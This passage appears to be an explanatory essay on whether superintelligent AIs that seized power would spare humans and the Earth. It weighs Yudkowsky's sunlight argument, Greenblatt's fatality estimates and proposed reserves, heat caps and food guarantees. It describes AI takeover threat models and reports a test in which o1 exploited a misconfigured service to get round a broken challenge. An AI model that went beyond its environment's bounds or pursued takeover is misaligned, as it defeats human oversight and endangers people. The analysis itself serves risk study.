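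The stranger also couldn't get the money by selling Arnault a biscuit, even if it were worth that much to him, because he can buy one for less elsewhere. People who hoped to pay for their sunlight would have a similar problem. They would have to use the light to make something that the AIs valued more than what the AIs could make with it themselves, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could do that.

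The argument also requires at least one AI that wants all the sunlight, and Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect one. If an AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would consider it a failure and build another AI. A lazy AI might build a tireless one to do its work. And an AI whose goal has a hundred parts would want all the sunlight if even one of those parts benefited from ever more energy.

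Yudkowsky also describes a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text. The program failed to start because of a fault in the test, so the model searched the network, found a misconfigured service, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text. This is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but not that it produces an insatiable goal, since the task was complete once the model had the text. The point about developers is stronger, because building easygoing AIs doesn't protect people if someone keeps building ambitious ones.

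### Whether slight care would be enough

Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that wanted people to live could easily spare the resources. The main reply is that even a very slight wish would be enough. According to a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that superintelligent AIs might care a little about what happens to people, and Carl Shulman largely agrees. People often treat the weak this way. For example, they spend far more than a trillionth of the world's yearly output, or about $100, on protecting animals that are of no use to them.

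Other readers criticised the comparison with Arnault. One estimated that he had given about $100 million to charity, which is over a million times the $77. Another pointed out that people would be asking to keep something they already have, and that this is easier to grant than a request for a gift. But Yudkowsky doesn't deny that Arnault gives money away. Arnault chooses which causes to support, and an AI might not choose to support people.

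In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if AIs seized power, keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Preserving the Earth would take more resources than sheltering people, but probably still less than a billionth of what the AIs could eventually reach. Keeping people only as emulations might take about a trillionth.

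An AI that cared very little about people might keep them alive in whatever way used the fewest resources. Greenblatt notes that it could boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people in a shelter. Slight care is therefore a much better reason to expect some people to survive than to expect the Earth to stay habitable.

Greenblatt also describes three situations in which slight care would not even keep people alive:

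- **The AI is impatient.** If it values everything 5 per cent less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay costs it about 0.4 per cent of everything, or about four million times a billionth.
- **AIs are racing one another.** Suppose two equal blocs each double in size every month. If one of them pauses for a month to protect people, its share of the total falls from a half to a third.
- **The AI never gets round to it.** Human organisations are bad at carrying out very small, cheap aims that have nothing to do with their main work, and AIs might be too.

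A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay adds that an AI might be willing to pay only a dollar to keep someone alive when doing so costs much more. If other machines were rapidly taking the Earth apart, air and food would have to be manufactured at great expense. Another commenter worries that an AI might care about a distorted version of people and keep them in conditions they would hate.

These writers disagree mainly about what AIs will want. Greenblatt guesses there is an 85 per cent chance that AIs which had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared about them or because other civilisations would reward them for it. A reader who commented on his notes agreed that slight care could be enough, but put the chance that AIs would have even that much at 10 to 15 per cent. Both figures are personal judgements. Evidence about how training shapes AI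 goals would be far more useful here than better measurements of the Sun or the climate, which wouldn't settle the disagreement.

A slight preference can also be too weak if an AI is very capable and has an insatiable goal. In Mohseni's model, if people needed only the Earth's share of the resources, the minimum care required would rise from about 7 parts in 100 million at a capability of 100 to 0.88 at a capability of 10 billion.

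Barnett argues that an AI with a limited goal has little reason to harm people. This is convincing once the AI can get what it needs beyond the Earth, but while it is confined here, even a modest goal could be disastrous. A thousand times today's energy use is only about a twenty-billionth of the Sun's output, but releasing that much heat on the Earth would make it uninhabitable.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts Greenblatt's picture of people dying as a side effect of industrial growth, because he thinks they would resist. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. If he is right, an AI deciding whether to spare people would have to consider what they might do to it, as well as the sunlight they used.

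### Reserves, caps and guarantees

People could ask for several kinds of protection, and a digital population would be most tempted to violate each one at a different time.

| Arrangement | Who would monitor it | When a breach would be most tempting |
|---|---|---|
| The whole Earth as a human reserve | People could look for mines and factories on the ground, but digital minds would probably watch the space around it | While the Earth is the main industrial base, and again if other rocky planets run out |
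| A cap on heat and land use | Satellites that measure infrared, and inspectors at large sites | When industry has reached the cap and can't yet expand elsewhere |
| Energy and food guaranteed in kind | The people who receive them | During a shortage or a war, if people can no longer feed themselves |
| Heavy industry moved into space | Telescopes and inspectors, mostly under digital control | During the move, and again when the industry in space dwarfs everything on the Earth |

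A reserve covering the whole Earth would at first deprive the digital side of almost everything, because all the world's chip factories and power stations are here. A smaller reserve would be easier to agree on. It could protect farms and forests from construction, but heat and polluted air would still cross its borders, so people would also need a cap on heat and air pollution.

Waste heat is hard to hide. A 10-gigawatt data centre covering one square kilometre gives off 10,000 watts per square metre, about forty times what the average square metre of the Earth absorbs from the Sun. A satellite could easily detect that. People could also check total waste heat with thermometers, but the oceans delay much of the warming for decades, and industry growing at 30 per cent a year would be nearly 14 times as large after ten years.

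A cap is also vulnerable to small violations. Suppose 100 equal digital blocs together release 4 watts per square metre, the most that the cap allows. If one bloc then used 10 per cent more energy than its share, the extra heat would warm the Earth by only about 0.003°C. Countries that burn too much coal suffer from the warming, whereas the digital blocs would lose very little even if all of them cheated.

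The digital side might offer to cool the Earth instead of using less energy. Mirrors that reflected about 1.7 per cent of the sunlight the Earth now absorbs would cancel 4 watts of heat per square metre. But people would depend on the mirrors, and if they failed while the machines kept running, the warming they had prevented would happen quickly.

A guarantee in kind promises people fixed amounts of food and energy, whatever they cost. This protects people whose incomes grow more slowly than the price of land. Ten kilowatts for each of eight billion people would be four times today's energy use and would release about 0.16 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, so even a generous guarantee is compatible with a cap on waste heat. The guarantee would become harder to afford if the human population grew.

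People would notice at once if the food stopped, but they might be unable to do anything about it. In 1876 the US Congress refused to fund further rations for the Sioux unless they gave up the Black Hills. By then many of the Sioux could no longer live by hunting and depended on that food. People with their own farms and a few years of stored grain would be much harder to threaten, so guaranteed food deliveries are safer as an addition to farmland than as a replacement for it.

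Moving heavy industry into space would reduce heat and construction on Earth, but it would also shift power away from anyone who stayed behind. Bostrom and Shulman expect that a society with access to resources in space could quickly outgrow one without it, and that the weaker society would eventually be powerless in a conflict. They think competitors may be more likely to race for overwhelming military strength than to attack at once. The winner could then coerce the others with little loss to itself.

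Bostrom and Shulman also point out that most of the solar system's resources lie outside any existing territory, so today's borders and property rights are not a stable basis for dividing them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim the Moon or other celestial bodies, but it doesn't specify how to share what machines extract there. Bostrom and Shulman want governments to add to the treaty to reduce the risk of conflict over those resources.

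To protect people on the Earth, such an agreement would have to cover sunlight, waste heat and the Earth's material. People would need to settle it before factories in space could build more factories without supplies from the ground. Until then, people who controlled launch sites or chip plants could still delay the expansion. Afterwards, the digital side would give up much less by sparing the Earth, but people could no longer use the threat of delay to insist on it.
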